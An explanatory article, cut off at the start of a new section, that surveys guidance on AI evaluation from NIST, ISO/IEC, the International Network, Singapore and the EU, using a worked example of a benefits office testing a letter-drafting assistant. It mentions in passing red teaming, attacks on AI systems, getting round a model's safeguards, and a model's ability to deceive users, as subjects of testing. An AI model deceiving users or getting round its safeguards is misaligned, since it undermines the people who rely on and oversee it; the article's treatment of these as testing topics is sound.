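# Standards for AI evaluation: why there is no single one, and which practices the guidance documents share

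## What an AI evaluation measures and what a standard would settle

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that produces evidence for a claim or a decision. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Government institutes, testing firms and academic groups evaluate them from outside, and an organisation considering an AI product may run its own test before committing. Much of this work relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items (single questions or tasks) with a scoring rule, and the result is usually a percentage.

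*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book of measurements on openly downloadable language models, suggests reading an evaluation's percentage score as a statement that this model, run in this way on this workload, got this score, rather than as a property of the model, like the weight of a car. Two careful evaluators could make different choices about each part of that statement. Several bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now publish advice on those choices, but no single document governs all evaluations.

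An evaluation should also state whether it tests a model or a system. A model is the trained network that produces outputs from inputs. A system is the model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, filters and users, as deployed. The same weakness can take different forms in the two. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AISI, 2026) gives the example of made-up facts, where a general-purpose model may fabricate a historical event and a customer-service chatbot may fabricate a refund policy. It adds that a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once its users add their own data, filters and longer conversations.

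### One evaluation from question to result

In an invented example, a city benefits office is deciding whether to let an AI assistant draft replies to letters. It has 500 past letters with known correct answers, and it wants at least 90% of drafts to be correct.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice of draft guidance, divides an evaluation into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Within these stages, the evaluator has to make smaller choices, nearly all of which can change the score.

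**Purpose.** The office wants to make a decision about its own letters, but an evaluation can have other purposes. NTIA, in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, separates checking a claim about a system from testing the system against independent criteria. Suppose the assistant's supplier advertises 95% accuracy on customer letters. That may be true of customer letters in general even if the assistant gets fewer than 90% of benefits letters right.

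**Construct.** Next the office has to define the construct, which is the ability or property that an evaluation is meant to measure. Here it is skill at answering benefits questions, but that phrase doesn't settle which answers count as correct. A draft might state the right weekly amount but the wrong deadline for an appeal. The score will be higher if the office counts that draft as correct.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for this property. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence that their benchmark had it. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict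 how well it handles larger numbers. The benefits office could make the same mistake without noticing. If its archive holds mainly letters that staff could settle quickly, the test measures skill at easy letters.

**Test items.** The office could use a public benchmark or build a test from its own 500 letters. Public benchmarks are cheap and allow comparison with other models, but fewer than 10% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Organisations that deploy AI seem to prefer tests tailored to their use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which the Singapore-based foundation matched 17 deployers of AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the pilot's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants mostly relied on test data specific to the use case and rarely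 used off-the-shelf test sets, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content.

In a home-made test item, the "known correct answer" to an old letter may be wrong because a caseworker made a mistake or because the rules have since changed. Items written by experts can also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, reports an error rate of 43% across the first three tiers of the original version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

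Testing on old letters may also limit external validity, the degree to which test results hold under real conditions of use. Last year's post may contain few letters in Polish or few questions about a benefit that the city introduced in the spring. The assistant could then do well on all 500 test letters but badly on new ones.

**The system under test** is the exact model or system version that an evaluation measures. For the office, it should be the whole assistant, including its instructions, its access to the benefits rulebook and any filter on its output. A test of the bare model would not show how the assistant performs. For systems that act in several steps, the surrounding software can affect results a good deal. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing the program that operates the model and supplies its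 tools made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

A model also runs under settings that its users seldom see, such as the maximum length of an answer. Verma changed only this limit when testing one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set. The limit is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The benefits assistant's score could fall for the same reason, though by less, if a limit cut off the last paragraph of a long reply, which often contains the decision on the claim.

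In another experiment, Verma put five worked examples before each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five different orders of the same examples.

These figures come from small models and may not hold for every model and test. The answer-length limit, which mattered so much when it was very low, hardly mattered at higher values. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, seven of the 1,319 final answers changed. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that could have come from chance. But an evaluator can't tell in advance which settings won't affect the score, so they have to fix and record them all.

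**Scoring.** A person or a program must then decide which answers are correct. Even when the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, a program has to find that number in the model's text. Verma ran three such programs on the same stored answers from Qwen3-8B, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The lowest score came from a program that sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

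Letters are harder to grade because two drafts can give a claimant the same correct answer in different words, so a program that looks for matching text will mark good drafts as wrong. Caseworkers could read all 500, but that would take staff time. An automated grader (a language model or program that scores answers in place of a person) would be quicker, but the best tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are language models, which also make errors.

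**Analysis.** If the office uses all 500 letters for the final test and 460 drafts are correct, the score is 92%, two points above the target. A different batch of 500 letters from the same post would have given a slightly different score by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, here about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, here from 89.6% to 94.4%, so it includes figures below the 90% target. If the office repeated the test many times with fresh letters, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the assistant's true accuracy on letters of that kind.

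Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The office has no further use for replies to the 500 old letters, so it cares about the wider population and needs the interval. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

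**Report.** Finally, the office writes down what it did. A result is reproducible if another evaluator who follows the same procedure on the same system gets the same result, within the expected variation. Some variation remains even when the model's randomness is set to zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. To make repetition possible, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), advises evaluators to keep the full record of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings. The International Network brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

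Without such a record, a disagreement between two scores can be impossible to resolve. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and averaged 55%, with a margin of 3 points. It attributed the gap to settings but could not say which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the randomness setting.

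### Four kinds of document that go by the name of standard

Repeated episodes like that one lead people to ask for a standard. They may mean any of four things, which differ in who writes them and whether anyone has to follow them.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts through a set procedure of drafting, comment and vote. The definition that HZN, Croatia's standards body, publishes is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. US federal policy, as NIST summarises it, reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for documents whose drafting was open and balanced, with due process, a route of appeal and a search for consensus. At the international level, a draft in 1994 needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted, according to ISO/IEC (1994), a guide from the two bodies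 that jointly write information-technology standards. Companies adopt a formal standard because customers expect it or because a contract or law refers to it, since the standard is not binding in itself.

A guidance document is published advice on good practice that binds nobody unless a law or contract adopts it. NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations and the International Network's text are both examples. An institute can write such a document with its own staff and revise it when the technology changes. It may ask for comments, as NIST did for 60 days, but national bodies do not vote on the document.

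Legal requirements are binding. Legislators can write the technical rule into the law itself, or the law can point to a standard or a code of practice, which then has legal force for whomever the law covers. A contract can also make guidance binding, but only on the parties to it. If the benefits office wrote into its purchase agreement that the supplier must follow NIST's guidance, the supplier would have to follow it, although NIST calls the guidance voluntary. Some documents fall between voluntary and binding. AI developers choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which offers them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that no flaw in the set-up produced the result.

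A reporting checklist is a list of facts that an evaluator should disclose. Verma's is short and covers only the length of answers: the limit, the lengths the model actually produced, the share of answers that hit the limit, and the conditions under which an answer ended. An evaluator can follow such a checklist and still run a bad test, but readers have a chance to notice. Anyone who saw that 100% of answers had hit the limit in the eight-token run would know to disregard the score of 0.08%. Bean and colleagues' checklist also covers how to design a benchmark, which makes it harder to distinguish from guidance.

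### A rule for testing and a pass mark

A second ambiguity applies to all four kinds of document. Some standards specify how to carry out a test, and others specify the result a product must achieve. Before its 2016 revision, OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised*, the US budget office's policy on federal use of standards, used "standard" to cover performance specifications as well as test methods and sampling procedures.

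A process standard might require the benefits office to draw the letters at random from a full year's post, have two caseworkers grade each draft independently, and report a 95% interval. A hospital or a bank could follow much the same rules. The 90% pass mark is harder to apply elsewhere, because an error rate that is tolerable for a chatbot answering questions about opening hours would be alarming in a clinic.

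Singapore AISI acknowledges that evaluators have no universal threshold and proposes two ways to set their own. They can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fix and retest the system until none appears. For the office, such a failure might be any draft that tells an eligible person they have no claim. They can also compare the system with something familiar, such as its previous version or the people who do the job now. If caseworkers get 87% of replies right on their own, requiring 90% from the assistant holds it to a higher standard than they meet.

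Some people who work with the guidance distrust the idea of passing altogether. NIST has drafted a framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes as a four-stage method for designing assessments around a particular system's risks and objectives. A commentary on the draft in Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies against setting out to show that a system has "passed". It says they should ask whether the evaluation was designed to provide the information they needed. That is sound advice for whoever designs the test, but the benefits office still has to decide yes or no, so it needs a passing threshold.

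A pass mark is close to meaningless, however, without a process for scoring the answers and judging the result. The office's 92% meets the target if "at least 90%" refers to the score, but misses it if the whole interval has to lie above 90%. The choice of scoring program can also change the outcome. On the same answers from the same model, one of Verma's three programs took the last number in each answer and produced a score of 90.37%, while another accepted only a number that followed a set marker and produced 87.87%. With a 90% pass mark, the model would have passed under the first program and failed under the second.

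## The documents that now guide AI evaluations

If the benefits office wanted to cite a document on testing in its purchase agreement, it could choose from at least eleven recent ones. Six are still drafts, and only the EU's code of practice is directly tied to a binding law.

NIST wrote five of the eleven documents. It published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not seem to have published a final version, and the International Network was still citing the January draft in July. NIST has since published drafts on other subjects. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates for describing datasets and models to the public. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a method for designing assessments. *Adversarial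 Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), from November, classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Later that month, NIST invited comments on a draft about uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). NIST has also finished two narrower reports, AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring systems already in use.

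The other six documents come from elsewhere. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered TS 42119-2, gives an overview of testing AI systems, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft of the next part, 42119-3. *Evaluate* is the part on testing in the Australian government's technical standard for its agencies. The remaining three are the International Network's guidance, a Starter Kit from Singapore, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code, whose Appendix 3 covers model evaluations.

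| Document | Issuer | Date and status | Subject | Intended users | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST | January 2026, draft | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Amironesei and Dunietz, for NIST | July 2026, draft | Public documentation of datasets and models | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Voluntary |
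| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | NIST | August 2026, draft | Custom assessments of AI systems | Organisations that want to measure the effects of their AI | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Hamin and colleagues, for NIST | 9 November 2026, draft | Attacks on AI systems, and defences | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | NIST | 24 November 2026, draft; comments to 22 February 2027 | Measuring uplift | Evaluators of uplift | Voluntary |
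| *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* | International Network | July 2026, final | Automated tests of models with existing benchmarks | Third-party evaluators | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO/IEC | November 2025, final | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Organisations that test AI systems | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | ISO/IEC | 2026, draft | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Organisations that develop, deploy or use AI | As for 42119-2, once final |
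| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3 | European Commission | 10 July 2025, final | Validity and reproducibility of model evaluations | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Developers choose whether to sign; signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications | AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media regulator, IMDA | 2026, version 1.0 | Safety and reliability of applications that use a language model | Organisations that build or test such applications | Voluntary |
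| Australian technical standard, statements 26 to 30 | Australian government | Published online | Testing a whole AI system before deployment | Government agencies | A contract can extend it to suppliers |

### NIST's new vocabulary and numbers

The newest NIST drafts can be hard to find because NIST changed both its vocabulary and its numbering in the autumn of 2026. It now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The new term covers all AI, including the benefits office's letter-drafting assistant, and does not mean that a system surpasses human ability. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

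By the next day NIST had revised its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). That page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, so readers have to search for both the old and new terms. NIST's *Search Publications* now lists evaluation under the topic "SI measurement and evaluation" and uses "Agentic SI" for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

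The centre behind AI 800-2, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Papers from before the autumn call it CAISI.

New drafts appear in a series called Special Publication (SP) 2400, and their numbers don't reliably match those of older NIST documents. Hamin and colleagues describe SP 2400-102 as building on the "historical" NIST AI 100-2 series. But SP 2400-801, the uplift draft, is not a new edition of NIST AI 800-1, which is about managing the risk that people misuse AI. It's safer to search by title.

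### The three parts of NIST AI 800-2

The draft has a glossary and a part for each of its three stages of evaluation, with numbered practices in each part. Princeton University researchers respond to the practices in order in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

Practice 1.1 is to define the objectives of the evaluation, including whether to measure typical or extreme behaviour. NIST notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may need to measure a system's best or worst behaviour, and it classes measuring worst cases as an emerging practice. Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that fit the objectives.

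In the second part, practice 2.1 covers the protocol, meaning the full set of procedures for the test. NIST gives four principles for designing it:

- comparability between models
- external validity
- cost control
- performance optimisation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model does well

These can conflict. If the benefits office gives two competing assistants the same prompt, the prompt may suit one better than the other, even though the comparison looks fair. If it tunes a prompt for each, it learns more about what each can do but uses more staff time. Practice 2.2 appears to cover writing the test code, judging by the matching section in the International Network's guidance. Practice 2.3 covers tracking results, and 2.4 covers debugging.

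Practice 3.1, the first in the third part, is statistical analysis. NIST separates chance variation between runs from variation between samples of items, and cautions that the analysis may not account for other influences, such as prompt format. Practice 3.2 is to share details and data, including results for individual items as well as totals. NIST also describes releasing transcripts, the records of what the model received and produced, as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to qualify a report's claims.

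NIST asked commenters on AI 800-2 which practices are already established and which are only emerging. A formal standard usually codifies what a profession already does, so the request is a reason to treat parts of the document as proposals.

The draft concentrates on capabilities, although NIST says that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. The Princeton researchers object that capability scores provide little information about reliability. Suppose two assistants each get 92% of the office's 500 letters right. One fails on the same 40 letters every time, all of them about housing costs, so the office can send those letters to a caseworker. The other fails on a different 40 in each run, so the office doesn't know which drafts to distrust. A single run would not reveal this difference, because both assistants would score 92%.

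NIST treats the number of runs per item as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly.

The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks and are recommending their own metrics. But the argument about the two assistants doesn't depend on any of that. How much it should worry the office depends on who reads the drafts. The researchers point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work and inadequate when it acts alone.

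### How ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adapts software testing

Software testers had international standards before language models came into general use. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series is meant for any organisation and any form of software testing. Two ISO/IEC committees, one for software engineering and one for AI, wrote TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to explain how the series applies to AI. Voting on the final draft ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO published the finished text that November. It is a technical specification, which has different approval criteria from a full international standard.

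Most of the adaptation consists of taking an existing part of the 29119 series and explaining how to use it on an AI system:

- 29119-1 introduces the concepts of software testing, which carry over to any AI system.
- 29119-2 describes test processes at three levels: the organisation, the management of testing, and the running of tests on working software.
- 29119-3 defines test documents and supplies templates for them.
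- 29119-4 sets out techniques for designing tests.

TS 42119-2 also draws on ISO/IEC 20246, a standard for how people review documents and other work products. The committees supplemented this older material with test types for data quality and for AI models, and with new measures of test coverage, the extent to which a set of tests has exercised the software.

The approach starts from risk. Suppose the benefits office worries that its assistant will quote last year's payment rates. The office would first judge how likely and how harmful that mistake is, then choose tests to match. It might check that the rulebook the assistant consults is current, and write test letters whose correct answers changed this year. NIST's draft, AI 800-2, starts instead from what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluation on 500 old letters could follow every practice in the draft and still miss the outdated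 rates if few of those letters mention a rate. Risk-based testing can also miss failures that nobody thought to list.

The draft of 42119-3 adds formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a system can do) and simulation. Part 7 of the series covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Part 8 covers assessing generative systems that take text and return text, such as the benefits assistant. Cost may limit how many people read the series, since ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of TS 42119-2. NIST and the International Network provide their guidance for free.

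Australia's standard also starts from software testing. *Evaluate* assumes that agencies already know how to test ordinary software and adds what is different about AI. For example, changing an AI system's parameters can have larger consequences than a small change to an ordinary program, so agencies need to repeat more of their earlier tests after each change.

### The International Network's areas of agreement

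Members of the International Network met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network in 2026, reported the outcome the following February. It lists eight areas of consensus:

- Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
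- They should report their methods and reasons in enough detail for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and choose prompts and settings accordingly.
- Even with limited resources, they should check the quality of their results, for example by analysing transcripts.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately, including any capability elicitation (adjusting prompts, settings and tools to show what a model can do).
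- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should estimate uncertainty and design tests with real conditions in mind.
- Evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from one to another.

Few people would dispute most of these eight points. None includes a number, such as a minimum sample size or a maximum margin of error, so two institutes could endorse all eight and still run very different tests. The points on transcripts and languages require the most work. To meet the one on languages, the benefits office would need enough letters in Polish to learn whether the assistant handles them as well as letters in English.

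The members also recorded five open questions. The first is whether evaluations should use a risk model, a theory of how the property under test could lead to real harm. A risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, but some tests, such as public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk. In TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC had already made risk the basis for choosing tests, so software testing has a working answer to a similar question. Members also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be.

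Three institutes have since published answers to the other questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute addressed how to test whole systems. Canada's argued that evaluators should share as much as possible, except for sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons or methods for getting round a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators who are short of money and time to work out which results would change a decision, and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Each answer is the view of a single institute, and the Network's own guidance, from the same month, still describes the choice of priorities as an open question.

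### What the July 2026 guidance leaves out

The Network's first guidance document is for third-party evaluators, who test models that someone else developed. It covers evaluations that use automated graders, mostly tests of capability, including both multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers.

The Network chose this subject partly because new evaluators are likely to start with automated tests. The resulting scope is narrow and excludes most of what the benefits office is doing. The office is building its own test from old letters, but the guidance covers only existing evaluations. The office is also testing a whole assistant, while the guidance is about models, even though the February consensus was that evaluators should test systems as well. Once the office has its 92%, the guidance will be little help in interpreting it, because the Network put the interpretation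 of results out of scope.

The guidance also excludes six types of evaluation:

- Safeguard tests and red teaming, the subject of part 7 of the ISO/IEC series.
- Evaluations of agents, including their use of tools and their performance on long tasks. The Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.
- Expert capability assessments, which need specialists to judge whether a system can do professional work.
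- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model may be able to deceive a user, for instance, and hardly ever do so.
- Human uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. NIST's November draft covers this subject.
- Open-world evaluations, a new field that takes testing beyond fixed sets of items.

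The Network says it may cover these areas later. After a meeting in Seoul in July, its members planned further work, particularly on agents. For now, an evaluator who follows the guidance may learn how well a model performs on a benchmark but very little about whether someone could get around its safeguards with prompts.

Some terms also differ between the NIST and Network texts. NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". The Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, which others often call a benchmark, and "testing run" for the whole exercise, which others call an evaluation.

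### Who borrowed from whom

The Network's guidance "builds on" NIST's AI 800-2 and refers to it about ten times in the main text, so the ten governments and the US standards institute did not reach their apparent agreement independently. The two documents cover topics in nearly the same order through the first two stages. Three of NIST's four design principles reappear as principles in the Network's guidance, and the fourth has its own section under a new name. The Network's guidance has no section matching NIST's third stage, analysis and reporting.

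The Network added material from its other members. Much of the advice on elicitation, including a way to divide test items between tuning and final scoring, comes from the UK institute. The guidance refers to Singapore's Starter Kit for choosing an automated grader and a metric that suits a business purpose. These additions make the guidance more useful, but advice that appears in both the Starter Kit and the Network's text is a single recommendation.

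The February consensus has a similar history. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and hosting the San Diego meeting. It says this "preliminary consensus" reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. NIST adds that CAISI will use the Network to advocate for US interests, so the US government has reasons besides good measurement to want its text to spread.

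Academic work provides less of an outside check than one might expect, because the same people worked on several of the papers. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), a joint UK and US paper, lists Hamin of NIST, Kapoor, Luettgau and Ududec among its authors. Kapoor also helped write the reliability study behind Princeton's criticism of AI 800-2, and Luettgau and Ududec contributed to the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. The Network's guidance cites all three works. Several papers from overlapping groups are weaker support for a practice than the same number from unconnected groups, though such overlap is not improper in a small field, and people who work together can still disagree, as Princeton's comment shows. The endorsement of ten governments mainly shows that they all find the advice acceptable.

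Agreement between documents is stronger evidence when they have separate origins. The clearest example comes from software testing. The 29119 series tells testers to plan and document their tests, and Australia's standard requires agencies to give the system a formal version before the tests used to decide on deployment. The Network likewise advises evaluators to fix their objectives first and to record the model version and settings. Planning, documentation and version control therefore have support from two traditions.

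Only one source supports capability elicitation. The practice is of little use in ordinary software testing, because a payroll program doesn't calculate tax better when the tester rewords the request. The lack of outside support is therefore no evidence against elicitation, but the case for it has to rest on experiments with AI models.

The Princeton researchers examined safety standards for aircraft, nuclear power, cars and industrial control, and found four shared concerns: consistent behaviour, robustness when conditions change, predictable failure and limits on harm. They consider this overlap strong evidence that the four are fundamental. They devised the four categories themselves, which weakens that evidence somewhat. Still, aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be, and that rule did not come from language-model benchmarks.

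Defence and medicine have long histories of testing too. Armies tested weapons on ranges, and drug regulators required clinical trials, well before language models existed. The Network has also borrowed preregistration, in which researchers settle their plan before they collect any data, from fields with far more experience of it than any AI institute has. It recommends the practice and describes it as widely adopted across research fields. In medicine, registering a trial in advance makes it harder to drop an unwelcome outcome once the results are in.

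The separate traditions may not stay separate for long. NIST plans to submit its documentation draft to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI, and hopes it will become an international standard. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST will be "just one voice among many" in that process. In 2025, NIST also published an outline for a similar draft on testing, which it wants to fit with ISO/IEC's existing standards. If the international committee adopts these texts, later agreement between NIST and ISO/IEC on the same points will not be independent, because the ISO/IEC standards will be based on NIST's drafts.

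## Why no single standard governs AI evaluations

The guidance documents share enough practices, including planning and record-keeping, that one standard could in principle replace several of them. People who write or study the guidance give several reasons it remains in separate documents: evaluations have different purposes, formal standards take years, nobody has authority over every evaluator, terms differ, some methods are secret, and developers gain from choosing their own tests. Some of these reasons rule out only a single test, while others would hinder even a common procedure.

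### Different purposes and different objects

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, gives three examples of why organisations test AI: to find out whether a product is ready for the market, conforms to a rule, or meets a particular need. The outline also separates verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. Validation therefore requires the evaluator to know what that use is. The benefits assistant's supplier can verify that every draft cites the rulebook, as the specification requires, but the office might still find during validation that claimants can't understand the drafts.

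Evaluators also test different things. NIST points out that a developer understands its model but seldom knows how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. Engineers often test each part of a complicated product and then test how the parts fit together. NIST warns that this works less well for AI, because models behave unpredictably and the parts of a system can influence each other in many directions.

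By 2028, the US government might test whether a model can hack computers, an auditor in Illinois might examine how the same model's developer assesses catastrophic risks, and a benefits office might count the model's mistakes in letters about housing costs. No single set of test items could serve all three purposes. But all three evaluators could fix their objectives in advance and record which version they tested, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series already provides one set of procedures for every kind of software testing. Differences in purpose therefore explain why there is no common test or pass mark, but not why there is no common procedure.

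### How long a formal standard takes

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing shows the pace of standards development. Part 2 is ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025). Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), is still a draft. NIST began trying to speed up the process in 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2022 | ISO/IEC registers part 2 as a project |
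| 10 November 2022 | ISO/IEC registers part 3, then numbered 17847 |
| 23 December 2024 | The committee ballot on part 2 begins |
| March 2025 | NIST announces its "zero drafts" project |
| July 2025 | ISO/IEC issues a draft of part 3; NIST publishes its outline on testing |
| October 2025 | ISO/IEC sends part 3 back to its committee |
| 3 November 2025 | ISO/IEC publishes part 2 |
| 6 February 2026 | ISO/IEC registers a second draft of part 3 for formal approval |
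| 30 July 2026 | NIST's testing draft is still an outline |
| August 2026 | Part 3 is still on sale as an ISO/IEC draft |

Part 2 took more than three years and eight months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5. ISO/IEC registered part 3 twenty days before ChatGPT came out, so work on it began before most people had used a chatbot of that kind. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, written under an agreement with NIST, Lane (2026) expects that AI standards will often lag behind the products they cover, particularly in generative AI.

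Almost three years passed between the registration of part 2 and its committee ballot. Publication followed about ten months later, so a quicker ballot would have saved months at most.

NIST aims its project at the earlier stage. A zero draft is a proposal, as complete as NIST can make it, that a standards body can use as its starting text. NIST asks the public which topics to cover, releases an outline, drafts the full text and revises it after further comments. The formal process begins after that. In the first pilot, NIST released the first full text of the draft on public documentation about 16 months after announcing the project. A year after publishing the outline for the testing standard, NIST had not yet released a full draft of it.

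NIST gives two reasons for the project. People who advise it want standards sooner, and they also want more kinds of expertise in the drafting, including from people affected by AI. These goals conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer.

NIST is also trying to make the testing standard general enough to remain useful as the technology changes. The outline includes definitions, a way to set objectives, and advice on budgets and staffing, but no detailed prescriptions for methods, because "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization". An appendix would describe current methods, though NIST expects that list to be incomplete. This approach seems sensible, but the benefits office would get little help from the finished standard with grading letters, beyond an instruction to define a correct one.

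Guidance documents don't have to take this long. The International Network finished its guidance about seven months after its meeting in San Diego. That guidance added one more document to the existing ones, so slow procedures can't fully explain why there is no single standard. They better explain why there is no detailed formal standard than why there are so many quickly written, general guidance documents.

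### Nobody can require everyone to use it

NIST's testing draft would take the same route as its documentation draft. The US committee, INCITS/AI, would have to propose the project, the international committee would have to accept it, and the members would then negotiate the text. Even the finished standard would be voluntary, so companies could ignore it.

Voluntary standards can still spread. The essay *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) contrasts ISO's strict voting procedures with the "rough consensus" used by the Internet Engineering Task Force. The task force's protocols became nearly universal without a world government to impose them, largely because a computer that uses a different protocol can't exchange data with the rest. An evaluator who departs from a common method isn't cut off in this way. If the benefits office invents its own scoring rule,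 it still gets a percentage, and it may notice the drawback only when it wants to compare its assistant with another city's.

Governments also compete over whose standards others will adopt. The 2025 US AI Action Plan, quoted by Abdu and Jacobs, aims to use the country's position in standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values". The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, calls benchmarks "diplomatic levers" and has warned that a Chinese-led system could put US firms at a disadvantage. Lane notes that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers. A standard that seems to favour one country's companies will have trouble winning votes from other countries.

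Differences in vocabulary make agreement harder still. Suppose the office's contract requires the supplier to "conduct an evaluation". NIST's outline defines an evaluation as any documented way of determining how far something meets set criteria, whereas the International Network's guidance defines it as a single set of tasks. A series of user interviews could qualify under NIST's definition. NIST's outline also says that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with usage in other fields.

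Most of these differences in terminology seem to result from separate drafting rather than cause it. A shared glossary would resolve many of them, and NIST plans to put definitions near the front of its standard. NIST also intends its new classification of attacks to give standards writers a common language. A few terms, however, hide a disagreement about what to test. NIST gives the example of an organisation that takes "system security" to mean the security of the model alone. Its evaluation would miss weaknesses in the servers and networks around the model.

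### Laws that require evaluation and leave the method open

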